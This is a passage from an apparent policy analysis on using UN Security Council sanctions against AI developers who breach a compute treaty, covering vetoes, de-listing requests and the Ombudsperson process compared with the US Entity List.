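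A permanent member could block any new AI sanctions programme, and any member of the committee could later block a listing. The system would therefore be nearly useless against an American or Chinese developer whose government protected it. It might work against a company that both governments wanted to stop, such as a smuggler supplying chips to a group outside the treaty.

Companies on most UN sanctions lists have little protection against mistakes. They can send a removal request to the Focal Point for De-listing, but the sanctions committee still decides whether to remove them. Only the list for Islamic State and al-Qaeda has an independent Ombudsperson, a post the Security Council created in 2009 amid court challenges such as *Kadi*. The Ombudsperson spends at least four months gathering information, then talks to the listed person or company and reports to the committee.

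If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them sends the case to the full Security Council. Removal from the US Entity List, by contrast, requires every department to agree. The Ombudsperson can't force a government to hand over secret evidence, and the process usually takes more than six months, but most applicants have been removed from the list. A company listed for a compute breach couldn't apply to the Ombudsperson unless the Security Council extended the office's mandate.
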